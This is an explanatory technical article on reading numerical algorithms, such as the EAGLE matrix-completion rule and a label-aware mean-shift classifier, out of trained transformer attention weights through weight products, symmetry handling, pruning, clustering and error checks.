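# Reading numerical algorithms out of trained transformer weights by pruning, clustering and matrix tests

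## What is extracted, and the mathematics it needs

A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of layers, each of which takes a table of numbers and outputs an altered table of the same size. Training sets the layers' weights through small corrections over many examples. When the task is mathematical, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix or solving a system of linear equations, the trained weights sometimes implement a recognisable numerical method, one step per layer. Algorithm extraction means recovering that method from the weights and writing it as an explicit formula.

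The running example comes from *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), in which Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in missing entries of matrices. In its simplest form, a layer of their basic network has four 20 × 20 weight matrices, or 1,600 trained numbers, so four layers have 6,400. The rule they extracted, which they named EAGLE, consists of four short lines of algebra and two constants, with no trained matrices. Researchers can therefore run it on matrices of any size, compare it with textbook methods and prove theorems about how fast it converges, which would be awkward or impossible with 6,400 unexplained numbers.

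The extracted methods are usually iterative. They start from a poor answer and repeatedly improve it with a step that takes little computation. A classical example computes the reciprocal of a number a without dividing. Given a guess x, the next guess is x(2 − ax). For a = 4 and a first guess of 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499, and each step squares the relative error. Similarly, the layers of the networks in the running example can only add and multiply, but the answer to their task involves inverting a matrix. The method in their weights therefore has to approximate the inverse by multiplication, in as many steps as the network has layers.

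### Singular values, norm, rank and condition number

A matrix A with d rows and n columns turns a vector x of n numbers into a vector Ax of d numbers. Apply A to every vector of length one and the results fill out an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The lengths of its half-axes are the singular values of A, written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … in decreasing order. The singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ puts the same picture into algebra: Vᵀ rotates the input, the diagonal matrix Σ stretches each axis by its singular value, and U rotates the result. (The raised T stands for the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. "Rotates" here includes reflections.)

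The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, which is the greatest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values (Higham, *The singular value decomposition*). It also equals the number of linearly independent rows. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. For a diagonal matrix with entries 4, 1 and 0, the norm is 4, the rank is 2 and κ is 4.

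Trained matrices rarely have singular values that are exactly zero, so rank needs a looser definition. A matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.001 has an exact rank of 3, but a change of norm 0.001 can reduce it to rank 2. This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, which gives the distance from a matrix to the nearest one of lower rank. The numerical rank is the number of singular values clearly above the noise, and choosing the cutoff takes judgement.

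A large κ makes it harder to solve for x accurately. With κ = 1,000, A scales some directions a thousand times less than others, and solving for x has to magnify those components again, along with any error in them. A large κ also slows iterative methods, by an amount that depends on the method.

### Least squares and gradient descent

Suppose that each column of A is an input of d numbers and that the matching column of a second matrix B is the output observed for it. Linear regression by least squares looks for the matrix W that makes the sum of the squared entries of WA − B as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations,

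WAAᵀ = BAᵀ,

and if AAᵀ has an inverse, then W = BAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. If it has none, infinitely many choices of W fit equally well. The pseudoinverse, written with a raised plus sign, then settles the matter: it inverts the singular values that are not zero and leaves the zeros alone. The W it produces is the smallest of all the best-fitting ones, the property that *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix?* (2023) singles out as the most important. There is a price for working with AAᵀ. Its singular values are the squares of those of A, so its condition number is κ², and the lecture notes *Rethinking Least Squares* warn that forming such a product can be numerically unstable.

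Gradient descent avoids the inverse. It starts from some W, often zero, and repeats

W ← W − η(WA − B)Aᵀ.

The bracket is the current error of the fit. Multiplying it by Aᵀ gives the gradient, the direction in which half the squared error rises fastest, and the step size η sets how far to move against it. Along a direction in which A has singular value σ, each step multiplies the remaining error in W by 1 − ησ². If η exceeds 2/σ₁², the error in the strongest direction grows. If η is 1/σ₁², one step removes all the error in the strongest direction, but the weakest direction keeps a fraction 1 − 1/κ² of its error. At κ = 1,000, the error in the weakest direction shrinks by one millionth per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 2.3 million steps.

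Gradient descent can often predict decently long before it has solved the system. If the test inputs also have small components in the weak directions, errors in those directions barely affect the predictions. This is true of the matrices in the running example, so a small prediction error after a few layers does not by itself rule out gradient descent as the network's method.

### The task: a matrix with one block missing

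Lutz and colleagues cut each data matrix into four blocks and hide one:

```
X  =  [ A  C ]        Z₀  =  [ A  C ]
      [ B  D ]               [ B  0 ]
```

A has d rows and n columns. B adds d' rows below it, C adds n' columns to its right, and D is the small d' × n' block in the bottom-right corner. The network receives Z₀, with zeros in place of D, and has to produce D. Training uses only the mean squared error on D, and doesn't provide the normal equations or any other information about a solver.

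The task has an answer because X has low rank, and more exactly because X has the same rank as A. In that case every row of the lower half is a combination of rows of the upper half, so some matrix W satisfies both B = WA and D = WC. One can find a suitable W by least squares from A and B, which are visible, and then apply it to C. The result is the Nyström estimate,

D̂ = BAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁺C,

a formula that people who work with kernel methods also use to fill in a large table of similarities from a few of its rows and columns. The smallest possible case has one number per block. With A = 2, B = 6 and C = 5, the fit gives W = 6·2/4 = 3 and the estimate is 15, the only value that makes the second row a multiple of the first.

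The paper gives the estimate as BA(AAᵀ)⁺C, omitting the transpose on the first A. The block sizes require that transpose, and the paper's own convergence proof uses BAᵀ. Checking dimensions on the running example doesn't reveal the error, because A is square there and both BA and BAᵀ exist.

Ordinary regression is the case d' = n' = 1, where B is a row of n observed outputs, C is one new input, and D is a single number, the prediction for that input. With larger d' and n', the formula carries out several regressions at once, one for each row of B and each column of C. Since Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁺ equals A⁺, the estimate is BA⁺C, which treats rows and columns symmetrically. The rows of A can therefore also serve as inputs, with the entries of C as their outputs and B as the new input, and D̂ is the same. This row reading fits the network better, since attention works row by row.

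If noise is added to X, A generally has full rank, and its inverse magnifies the noise in the weakest directions. The Nyström formula still gives a definite value, but no longer the true D. A method that only partly fits the weakest directions can give a better estimate.

### The linear attention layer

The network consists of attention layers only, without the other components of a language model's transformer. With one attention head, a layer turns its present state Z into

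Z' = Z + (Z W_QK Zᵀ ⊙ M) Z W_VP.

The state keeps the block layout of Z₀ throughout, so one can speak of its A, B, C and D blocks at any depth. In the jargon each row of Z is a token. Written for a single row zᵢ, the layer does this:

zᵢ' = zᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ zⱼ W_VP,  with scores sᵢⱼ = zᵢ W_QK zⱼᵀ,

where j runs over the first d rows. Row i receives a weighted sum of other rows, and the scores are the weights.

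The matrix W_QK sets how the layer scores a pair of rows. If it were the identity, the score would be the ordinary dot product, large and positive for rows that point the same way. If it had ones on the diagonal for the first n columns and zeros elsewhere, the score would compare two rows by their A or B parts and ignore their C or D parts. In the trained network, W_QK is the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of a "query" and a "key" matrix. The matrix W_VP, the product of a "value" and a "projection" matrix, transforms a row before the layer adds it in. It can rescale, drop or mix columns.

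The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the mask M is a fixed table of ones and zeros. Its first d columns are ones and its last d' columns are zeros, which wipes out every score pointing to one of the bottom rows. Those rows contain the unknown D. They still receive updates from the rows above, but no row takes anything from them. (Lutz and colleagues describe the mask as blocking the incomplete columns, those of C and D. In the formula it acts on rows.)

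The leading Z is the residual term. With it, a layer adds a correction to the state instead of replacing it, so a layer whose weights are all zero changes nothing. The residual term also makes a stack of layers resemble an iterative method, since the gradient descent step above also adds a correction to the old value.

Layers with several heads compute one such correction per head, each with its own weights, and add them all up.

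"Linear" attention is a slightly misleading name. The state occurs three times in the correction, so every entry of Z' is a polynomial of degree three in the entries of Z, and four layers in a row give a polynomial of degree up to 81. What the name records is the absence of the softmax, the function that standard attention applies to each row of scores to make them positive and add up to one. Without it, one can put simplified weights into the formula and multiply out the blocks by hand. The softmax version, which Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, trained on systems of linear equations, reads

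Z' = Z + softmax(Z W_QK Zᵀ + M) Z W_VP.

Here the mask enters by addition before the softmax, and the output is no longer a polynomial.

### The data, the training and the three regimes

In the running example n = d = 18 and n' = d' = 2, so X is a 20 × 20 matrix and the network has to fill in four numbers. To make an X of rank 10, Lutz and colleagues draw two random 20 × 10 matrices R₁ and R₂ and set X = R₁R₂ᵀ/√10. The entries are Gaussian, with variances that fall by a factor of 0.7 from one column to the next, which brings the condition number of X to around 1,000. Half of the time they add noise of variance 0.01. Without noise, A has only 10 non-zero singular values out of 18, so AAᵀ has no inverse and the Nyström estimate needs the pseudoinverse.

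Lutz and colleagues trained the transformer with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight, at a constant learning rate of 0.001. They capped the norm of each gradient at 0.1 to keep training stable. Training ran for 20,000 steps on batches of 1,024 freshly drawn matrices, about 20 million in all, with the missing block always in the same position. The gradient descent one hopes to extract is separate from Adam. It runs inside the finished network, with the weights frozen, on one matrix at a time, whereas Adam changes the weights during training, across millions of matrices.

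The training loss spiked occasionally. Lutz and colleagues attributed the spikes to matrices with an unusually large ‖A‖, on which the learned iteration fails to converge. A method with a fixed step size also fails to converge when σ₁ is too large for the step, which is an early hint that ‖A‖ will matter in explaining the constants in the weights.

They trained networks under three regimes, each meant to imitate a practical limit on computing.

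In the unconstrained regime, every weight matrix has the full width of 20, and W_QK and W_VP can be any 20 × 20 matrices. The weights are easiest to interpret in this regime.

The computation-limited regime narrows the query and key matrices to r = 5 columns and the value and projection matrices to r + n' = 7. The products are still 20 × 20, but W_QK has rank at most 5 and W_VP at most 7, so neither can be the clean diagonal with 18 equal entries that the unconstrained network could use. The narrower matrices reduce the main term in the operation count for a layer of the extracted method from order n²d to order nrd.

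The distributed regime spreads the columns of A and B over M machines and gives each machine a copy of C and D. The run whose weights Lutz and colleagues display has three machines with six columns each. Every machine has its own attention head, and zeros in the query and key matrices confine the head's scores to that machine's data. The value and projection matrices are not restricted this way, so how much each machine sends to the others depends on training and is one of the things to read off the weights.

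### From matching known methods to finding unknown ones

The idea that such networks contain numerical methods took shape in 2022 and 2023. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one linear attention layer can perform exactly one step of gradient descent on a regression problem contained in its input. Starting from regression weights W = 0, one step on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) makes W proportional to the sum of the products yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for a new input is then proportional to the sum of the outputs yᵢ, each weighted by the dot product of xᵢ with the new input, and linear attention computes this kind of sum. When the researchers trained such layers, the weights agreed with this construction up to a rescaling. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and von Oswald and colleagues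 matched them by also transforming the inputs between steps, a variant they called GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), in *Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners*, proved that each layer of a linear transformer can be read as a variant of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the problem to make it easier. When trained on data with varying levels of noise, the networks learned a strategy that matched or beat many reasonable baselines.

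All of this work compares a network with a candidate algorithm chosen in advance, and that candidate can be wrong. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes another linear-attention transformer that, when trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, mainly uses an approximation to the closed-form least-squares solution. Gradient descent would have been the obvious guess. Extraction instead means starting from the weights and looking for the formula they implement, whether or not it has a name.

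The newer approach partly overlaps with the older one. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE is the same update as GD++ when D is a single number. They disagree with von Oswald and colleagues about what kind of method it is, placing it closer to a classical iteration for inverting matrices than to gradient descent. The 2026 softmax study has a stronger claim to novelty. Lutz and colleagues read off an operation that lowers the condition number of a linear system from the weights of a network trained only to predict, and they built it into a standalone algorithm called RAPID.

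The procedure starts by multiplying the trained matrices together into W_QK and W_VP. It then sets the small entries to zero and replaces the rest with a few shared values, checking that the prediction error does not change. If a block does not reduce to a simple pattern, it is tested for low rank and for the statistics of a random matrix. The few constants left in each layer can be compared across depth and with quantities such as ‖A‖, to look for one formula that covers them all. Putting the simplified matrices back into the layer equation gives the update rule. The last step is to run that rule beside the network and measure how far they diverge at each layer.

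## Putting the weights into a readable form

Examining the four matrices of a trained attention layer individually reveals almost nothing about how the layer computes its output. Infinitely many sets of four matrices produce exactly the same output, and which set training arrives at depends partly on the random starting values. Pruning and clustering make sense only for combinations of weights that the output depends on, so extraction starts by finding these combinations.

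### Query times key, value times projection

Take any invertible matrix G. Replace W_Q by W_Q G and W_K by W_K G⁻ᵀ, where G⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of G. The layer uses the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and there G cancels:

(W_Q G)(W_K G⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q G G⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

All the scores stay the same, so their softmax does too, as a short lemma in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states. For example, let W_Q and W_K both be the 2 × 2 identity and let G have the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). The new W_Q is then G itself, and the new W_K has the rows (1, 0) and (−3, 1). Both have their largest entry in absolute value off the diagonal, yet W_Q W_Kᵀ is still the identity. Because the new W_Q equals G, pruning it alone would only select which entries of an arbitrary matrix to keep.

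A second invertible matrix, H, can likewise transform the value and projection matrices without changing the layer's output, because the layer uses them only through the product W_VP = W_V W_Pᵀ. In the unconstrained regime of the running example, G and H have 400 entries each, so half of the 1,600 degrees of freedom in a layer's trained weights do not affect its output.

Keeping only the two products loses nothing. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proves that if W_QK has the highest rank that the width of W_Q and W_K allows, any two factorizations of it differ by exactly such a G. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves a local version for whole softmax layers with several heads. If the matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same W_QK, the only nearby weights that compute the same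 function are those obtained by transforming each head with its own G and H.

Their work also explains part of what the surplus numbers contain. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K keeps its random initial value throughout training, so some of what W_Q and W_K individually contain comes from the initialisation. Adam, which trained the running example, doesn't keep this matrix constant, but the choice of G is equally free under any optimiser.

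*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that in networks with bias terms, the biases have to change along with the matrices to keep the output the same. The attention-only networks here have no biases, so this step only requires multiplying the matrices together.

### A constant that moves between the products

Linear attention leaves one more freedom. Multiply W_QK by a number λ and divide W_VP by it:

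(Z (λW_QK) Zᵀ ⊙ M) Z (W_VP/λ) = (Z W_QK Zᵀ ⊙ M) Z W_VP.

Multiplying W_QK by λ and dividing W_VP by λ doesn't change the output, because the scores grow by a factor λ and the rows they multiply shrink by the same factor. Every term of the correction contains exactly one entry each from W_QK and W_VP, so the output depends only on the products of these pairs. For example, a layer with 2 on the diagonal of W_QK and −0.5 on the diagonal of W_VP gives the same output as a layer with 0.5 and −2.

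Henry and colleagues proved that, for a single layer of linear attention, rescaling by λ is the only way to change the two products without changing the layer's output, apart from degenerate cases such as both matrices having rank one. That leaves 799 meaningful numbers out of 1,600. They also remark that skip connections (the residual term) break the scaling symmetry. This applies to constants moved from one layer to another, but not to λ, which cancels inside the correction before the layer adds the correction to Z.

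This freedom affects how the constants can be interpreted. In the running example, the simplified W_QK has one constant, α₁, and W_VP has two, α₂ for the columns of A and B and α₃ for those of C and D. The update contains only the products α₁α₂ and α₁α₃, so a graph of α₁ alone against depth would show partly arbitrary numbers, and any trend in it might be meaningless.

Softmax removes this freedom. Scores of 1 and 2 become attention weights of 0.27 and 0.73, while doubling the scores gives 0.12 and 0.88. Rescaling W_VP can't undo this change because it multiplies both contributions by the same factor. Henry and colleagues proved that a single softmax layer whose output isn't always zero determines both products completely.

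However, their theorem assumes that the input rows can be anything. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score in a row, an invariance that *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) lists next to the query–key one. No change to W_QK adds such a constant when the inputs are arbitrary, but some changes do when the inputs are restricted, for example to labels whose entries always sum to one. This complicates one of the findings below.

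### Heads, signs and averages

Some of the preparation takes place before training, in the choice of architecture. The EAGLE networks and those in the 2026 classification study below consist only of attention layers with residual terms. A standard transformer also has fully connected layers and normalisation steps, which add further nonlinear functions and would lengthen the algebra that turns weights into an update rule. Because the networks studied are reduced, a full transformer trained on the same task may not contain the rules found in them.

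A linear attention layer adds up the corrections of its heads, so its output determines only the sum, over all heads, of the products of entries of W_QK and W_VP. With a single head, this leaves only the constant λ undetermined. With eight heads and a common mask, one can replace the eight W_QK matrices with mixtures of them, using any invertible 8 × 8 matrix of coefficients, and compensate by mixing the W_VP matrices. An individual head in such a layer may therefore be no more meaningful than an individual W_Q.

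Lutz and colleagues removed this problem by progressively pruning heads while tracking validation loss. Going from eight heads to one had little effect on test error in the unconstrained regime, and one head was also enough in the computation-limited regime.

Head pruning is harder to interpret when it fails. If a layer splits one computation evenly between two identical heads, deleting one halves the correction and raises the error, even though a single head with doubled weights would do the whole job. With linear attention, a rank calculation avoids this problem. Each head's W_QK is written as a column of 400 numbers and its W_VP as a row of 400 numbers, and their product is a 400 × 400 matrix. The numerical rank of the sum of these matrices over all heads is the number of heads the layer needs.

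Choosing λ = −1 flips the signs of both products, W_QK and W_VP, without changing the output, so each training run can end on either version in each layer. If half of the runs ended on each, their average would be roughly zero. Before averaging ten runs, Lutz and colleagues therefore made the large entries of W_QK positive and those of W_VP negative. The signs have to be opposite because each layer of the extracted method subtracts its correction.

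This fixes the sign of λ but not its size. The two equivalent layers above have constants 2 and −0.5 in one and 0.5 and −2 in the other. Averaging them gives 1.25 and −1.25, whose product is −1.56, while the product in each original layer is −1. To average weights from linear attention safely, one should first rescale each layer so that W_QK and W_VP have the same norm, or average the products α₁α₂ and α₁α₃ directly.

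Averages can also hide structure that differs from run to run, so they are better for confirming a pattern already found in single runs than for discovering one. In the computation-limited regime, the part of W_QK that acts on the columns of A and B is an 18 × 18 block of rank 5. In each run it looks like a projection onto five random directions, SSᵀ, where S is a sketch. Averaged over ten runs, it is close to the identity. Lutz and colleagues correctly count this as support for their reading, since the average of SSᵀ over random sketches is a multiple of the identity. But someone who saw only the average would conclude that this regime has a full-rank diagonal matrix, like the unconstrained regime, and would miss the sketching.

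### Coordinates that change from layer to layer

Multiplying matrices together removes the freedoms within a layer. A deep network can also have freedoms between layers. Suppose first that there is no residual term. A layer could then output ZC instead of Z, for some invertible matrix C, and the next layer could undo the change by using C⁻¹W_QK C⁻ᵀ and C⁻¹W_VP:

(ZC)(C⁻¹W_QK C⁻ᵀ)(ZC)ᵀ = Z W_QK Zᵀ.

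Henry and colleagues list this as one of the three freedoms of deep linear attention networks without skip connections, along with the constants and the matrices G. If W_QK is the identity in the original network, it becomes C⁻¹C⁻ᵀ in the new one and could look like noise. Working with W_QK and W_VP doesn't avoid this problem, because C changes both.

With a residual term, the freedom to change coordinates is no longer exact. The state always contains the original input in its original coordinates, so a layer can't pass on the whole state in new ones. But different weights can still produce nearly the same predictions, and training doesn't favor the weights that are easiest to read.

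Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Dynamics for In-Context Classification in Transformers*, ran into this problem with softmax networks that classify points. Each input row represents one point, with d columns for its features and K for its class label. The task doesn't depend on the order of the features or classes, but the trained weights did, and the products W_QK and W_VP showed little visible structure. The researchers' explanation is that a network can run a simple algorithm in coordinates that rotate from one layer to the next, which leaves the predictions correct but makes the internal states look disordered.

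Their remedy changes the training. In every layer, they do the following:

1. Draw a random order for the feature columns and, separately, a random order for the label columns. Let P be the permutation matrix that carries out both.
2. Reorder the columns of the state, which gives ZP.
3. Apply the attention layer, with its ordinary weights, to ZP.
4. Put the columns of the result back in their original order by multiplying by Pᵀ.
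5. Add the result to the original Z.

Each layer computes Z' = Z + Attn(ZP)Pᵀ, where P shuffles the columns of Z. Every layer gets a new P for each example at every training step. The rows need no shuffling because attention without position information already ignores their order.

A single fixed P would achieve nothing. With P in place, the layer behaves like an ordinary layer whose products are P W_QK Pᵀ and P W_VP Pᵀ, which are the same matrices with their rows and columns relabelled. Training could still reach any matrix W whatsoever by learning PᵀWP instead. The random redrawing changes this because the same weights now have to work for every order of the columns. With seven features and three classes there are 30,240 orders, and the layer does the same thing under all of them if

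P W Pᵀ = W for every P,

where W stands for either product.

This condition leaves a 10 × 10 matrix of 100 trained numbers with only six free values. Some permutation moves any given feature to the place of any other, so all the diagonal entries in the feature block must be equal. By the same argument, its off-diagonal entries must all equal one another. The label block has two free values for the same reason, and each of the two blocks that connect features with labels has one.

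The intervention therefore imposes much of the regularity that appears after it, and only what the network does with the six remaining numbers is a finding. The study behind RAPID used random rotations of the coordinates instead of random permutations.

### The classification study

Each input in the study is a small classification problem with its own rule. For each input, Lutz and colleagues draw K new random directions, one per class, and Gaussian points with d features. A point belongs to the class whose direction has the largest dot product with it. The network receives n labelled points and one query point with zeros in place of its label, and it must predict the query's class. The network is not given the directions. The task is hard because points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes.

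The main experiments use K = 3, d = 7 and n = 64, so the state has 65 rows and 10 columns. The networks have two, four or eight layers, with one softmax head per layer. A mask prevents any row from attending to the query. Training ran for 20,000 steps of Adam on batches of 8,192 fresh inputs, about 164 million in all. The starting weights were smaller than usual, which made training more stable. Without any intervention, the networks were competitive with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and deeper networks did better.

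With the permutations switched on during training, both products took on a simple form in every layer:

```
W  ≈  [ α I        0         ]
      [  0    γ (I + δ 11ᵀ)  ]
```

Here 1 is a column of ones, so 11ᵀ is a block filled with ones. In the trained network, three of the six values that the permutations allow are zero: the two connecting blocks and the off-diagonal entries among the features. Replacing each matrix's entries with four shared values (the two diagonals, the background of the label block, and zero) kept full accuracy. The learned weights also came close to satisfying P W Pᵀ = W, so the researchers could leave out the shuffling after training.

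The value of δ was consistently near −1/K. A label block with δ = −1/K subtracts from each label the average of its K entries, and Lutz and colleagues made this centring part of the rule. Write X and Y for the features and labels of the n examples, X̃ and Ỹ for the same with the query included, and a superscript c for centred labels. Each layer then computes

A = softmax(α X̃Xᵀ + γ Ỹᶜ(Yᶜ)ᵀ)

X̃ ← X̃ + α' A X

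Ỹ ← Ỹ + γ' A Yᶜ,

where A is now the table of attention weights, not the matrix block of the running example. The constants α and γ come from W_QK, α' and γ' come from W_VP, and all four vary from layer to layer.

The first line compares each point with all the examples and gives a high weight to those with similar features and the same label. The other two lines add a weighted average of the examples' features to the point's features, and a weighted average of their labels to its label. The query starts without a label, so in the first layer only its features decide which examples it attends to. That layer gives it a label based on theirs, which also influences its attention in later layers.

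Lutz and colleagues compare the rule with mean shift, a classical clustering method that repeatedly moves each point towards the average of its neighbours. Unlike mean shift, the rule also uses labels to help decide which points count as neighbours. These networks move the points, whereas gradient descent would have left them in place and adjusted a classifier.

The centring is less well supported than the rest of the rule, because the predictions on this task don't depend on δ. In a fully labelled input, each example's label entries sum to one, and under the simplified weights these sums stay equal across examples at every depth. The δ term in W_QK therefore adds the same amount to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output. The δ term in W_VP adds the same amount to every class, which doesn't change the output of the final softmax over the classes either.

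It may still come out near −1/K because the gradient is zero in a direction that has no effect, so the weights there can stay near their small starting values. A label block whose all-ones component is close to zero is centred, so the centring may be left over from the initialisation, even though it looks like a step of the algorithm. It would matter for inputs in which some points have no label, because the label entries of those points sum to zero.

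The same pattern appeared when the researchers retrained on other tasks. In one, they swapped each label for a random wrong one with 30% probability. In another, each point belonged to the nearest of several random centres. A third task gave the network eight labelled points and up to 120 unlabelled ones, with the classes pushed slightly apart. Accuracy on this task rose from about 72% to over 85% as they added unlabelled points, and the gain disappeared when they replaced those points with random noise. This fits a rule that moves points towards their neighbours, labelled or not. However, they found no constants for which the rule reliably separates two intertwined spirals.

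They proved that the rule, with fixed constants and a dominant label term, drives the query towards its correct class exponentially fast. The proof assumes that the query has a larger dot product with every example of its own class than with any example of another class. Data with points right up to the class boundary will rarely satisfy this, so the theorem shows that the rule can classify well-separated data, but it doesn't explain the networks' accuracy on the task they learned.

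### Whose algorithm is it?

One objection is that shuffling the columns during training produces a different network. The rule would then describe that new network, and the original, with its disordered weights, could be doing something else.

Lutz and colleagues anticipated this and compared constrained with unconstrained networks on 2,048 inputs, using three measures. The first is the probability that a network assigns to the correct class. The second is query sensitivity, which is how much each class score changes when each feature of the query changes slightly, and it describes the decision rule near that query. The third is context sensitivity, which is how much each class score changes when each example changes slightly, and it indicates which examples the network relies on.

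The baseline was a comparison between unconstrained networks from different training runs. The control was a comparison of results for two unrelated inputs, where there should be no agreement.

On the same input, a constrained and an unconstrained network agreed about as well as two unconstrained ones. The rank correlation was above 0.95 for query sensitivity and about 0.8 for context sensitivity, but close to zero for unrelated inputs. When the researchers averaged the predictions of five runs of each kind, one set of probabilities accounted for more than 96% of the variation in the other (R² > 0.96). The accuracy curves were also indistinguishable when the researchers varied the depth from 2 to 16 layers, the number of examples from 8 to 40, the number of features from 6 to 18, and the margin between the classes.

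They conclude that the intervention changes how the weights express the algorithm but not the algorithm itself, so the constrained network is a faithful proxy for the original.

The agreement is real but less precise than that conclusion suggests. Averaging five runs removes the peculiarities of each run, so the R² compares two groups of networks and is weaker evidence about any single one. R² was also lower on other tasks, at above 0.95 for the nearest-centre task and 0.92 with unlabelled points. The constrained network with three constants per matrix matched the unconstrained one as well as before, but with δ fixed at −1/K and two constants per matrix, R² fell to about 0.9. Since δ shouldn't affect the predictions on this task, the drop presumably comes from how the researchers set the remaining constants.

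A more serious gap is that all three measures test only the networks' external behavior. Both kinds of network learned the same task to the same accuracy, so both approximate the same ideal classifier and will tend to have similar outputs and sensitivities even if they use different algorithms. The control with unrelated inputs can't rule this out, because any competent classifier would pass it. A harder control would run a different algorithm of similar accuracy, such as logistic regression, on the same inputs. The case for a shared algorithm would be much stronger if the constrained network's sensitivities matched the unconstrained network's clearly better than the control's did.

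The intervention also excludes some algorithms. Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations, removes the unknowns one after another. Their order affects each step but not the final answer. If an unconstrained network had learned such a method, the network trained with random permutations would have had to learn a different one, and the two could still have agreed closely in their predictions. Lutz and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They describe their approach as best suited to mechanisms that respect the symmetry in every layer, and note that they tested it only on synthetic tasks with obvious symmetries.

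Comparing the hidden states layer by layer would be more direct, but the unconstrained network may represent them in different coordinates, which is the problem the intervention was meant to solve. The coupled update is therefore well established as the rule of the constrained networks and a good hypothesis about the unconstrained ones.

The linear networks in the EAGLE study reached nearly diagonal products without any shuffling, so Lutz and colleagues pruned and clustered the weights of the same networks they wanted to explain.

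## Pruning and clustering the weights while checking the error

A heat map of a trained W_QK from the EAGLE study shows a strong diagonal on a faint background. The background entries are small but not zero, and the diagonal entries are only roughly equal, so the matrix contains 400 different numbers. Pruning and clustering replace them with two or three values, and the change in the network's predictions measures the error this introduces.

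### The procedure

Lutz and colleagues simplified each weight product of each layer separately. With W standing for either W_QK or W_VP, the procedure can run as follows:

1. Add up the absolute values of all entries of W and divide by the number of entries. Set the threshold τ to 1.5 times this mean.
2. Set every entry whose absolute value is at most τ to zero.
3. Group the remaining entries into a few clusters of similar value, and replace each entry with the mean of its cluster.
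4. Put the simplified matrices back into the layer equation and run the network on fresh inputs.
5. Compare its predictions with those of the original network and with the true answers.
6. Repeat with more or fewer clusters, and keep the smallest number that leaves the predictions almost unchanged.

Lutz and colleagues found the constant 1.5 by trial and didn't tune it further. They settled on two values for W_QK (0 and α₁) and three for W_VP (0, α₂ and α₃). In the computation-limited regime, they extracted a sketch matrix instead of thresholding, which would damage the low-rank matrices.

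To choose the number of values, they measured how far the predictions moved when they set weights to zero, averaged over ten training runs. Their yardstick was the trained network's own mean squared error, about 0.001. (Answering zero every time would give an error of roughly 0.1 on this data.)

Staying below the network's own error is a lenient standard. When Lutz and colleagues later tied two of the constants by one ratio for all layers, they reported that this step produced a squared error of 0.00035, which was still below 0.001. If the shift in the predictions is unrelated to the network's own mistakes, the squared errors add up, and the total rises by 35%. This standard is good enough to identify the main rule, but it can miss small terms that the network uses.

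Both comparisons in step 5 are necessary. Pruning can lower the error against the true answers, for instance by removing noise left over from training, but the pruned network may still compute something different from the original. For extraction, the comparison with the original's predictions matters more. Averages can mislead because the few matrices on which the iteration diverges can dominate them, so the median difference is worth reporting as well.

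### What the threshold does to two test matrices

Step 2 produces a sparse-looking matrix from almost any starting point. Two calculations, neither of them from the EAGLE study, make this clear.

Take a 20 × 20 matrix with the value a in 18 diagonal positions and noise of mean absolute size 0.02a in the other 382. The mean absolute entry is

(18a + 382 × 0.02a)/400 = 0.0641a,

so τ is about 0.096a. The diagonal entries are ten times larger than that and stay. If the noise is Gaussian, its standard deviation is 0.025a and only about one noise entry in 8,000 exceeds τ. In 19 matrices out of 20, the rule removes all the noise and nothing else.

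In a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute entry is 0.798σ, so τ is 1.197σ. About 77% of the entries are smaller than τ in absolute value, and they account for 30% of the squared norm (the sum of all squared entries). Pruning them leaves a matrix that is more than three quarters zeros, although the original had no structure.

The same calculation for other matrices gives:

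| Entries of the 20 × 20 matrix | Entries removed | Squared norm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 equal diagonal entries, weak noise elsewhere | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Independent, Gaussian | 77% | 30% |
| Independent, uniform between −c and c | 75% | 42% |
| Independent, Laplace (a sharper peak and longer tails) | 78% | 19% |
| All of the same absolute size | 100% | 100% |

The share of entries removed from the three random matrices hardly depends on their distribution, because the pruning rule largely determines it. In any matrix, at most two thirds of the entries can have an absolute value above 1.5 times the mean absolute value, so the rule always removes at least a third. If all entries have the same absolute value, the rule removes every one, even if their signs form a regular pattern. Sparsity after thresholding is therefore not evidence that the trained matrix was sparse.

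The Gaussian case is also plausible. According to *Simultaneously Optimizing Weight and Quantizer of Ternary Neural Network* (2018), the usual penalty on squared weights pushes the weights in ordinary trained layers towards a bell-shaped distribution.

The squared norm is more informative, since the rule removes 1.3% of it in the diagonal example and 19% to 42% in the random ones. Even in the diagonal example, though, the 382 noise entries form a matrix with a spectral norm of about 0.2a, so in the worst direction they change the output by about a fifth of what the diagonal contributes. Whether this matters depends on the inputs, and the only way to find out is to run the network. Another useful test is to shuffle the small entries among their positions instead of deleting them. If they are noise, the predictions should be about as good as before.

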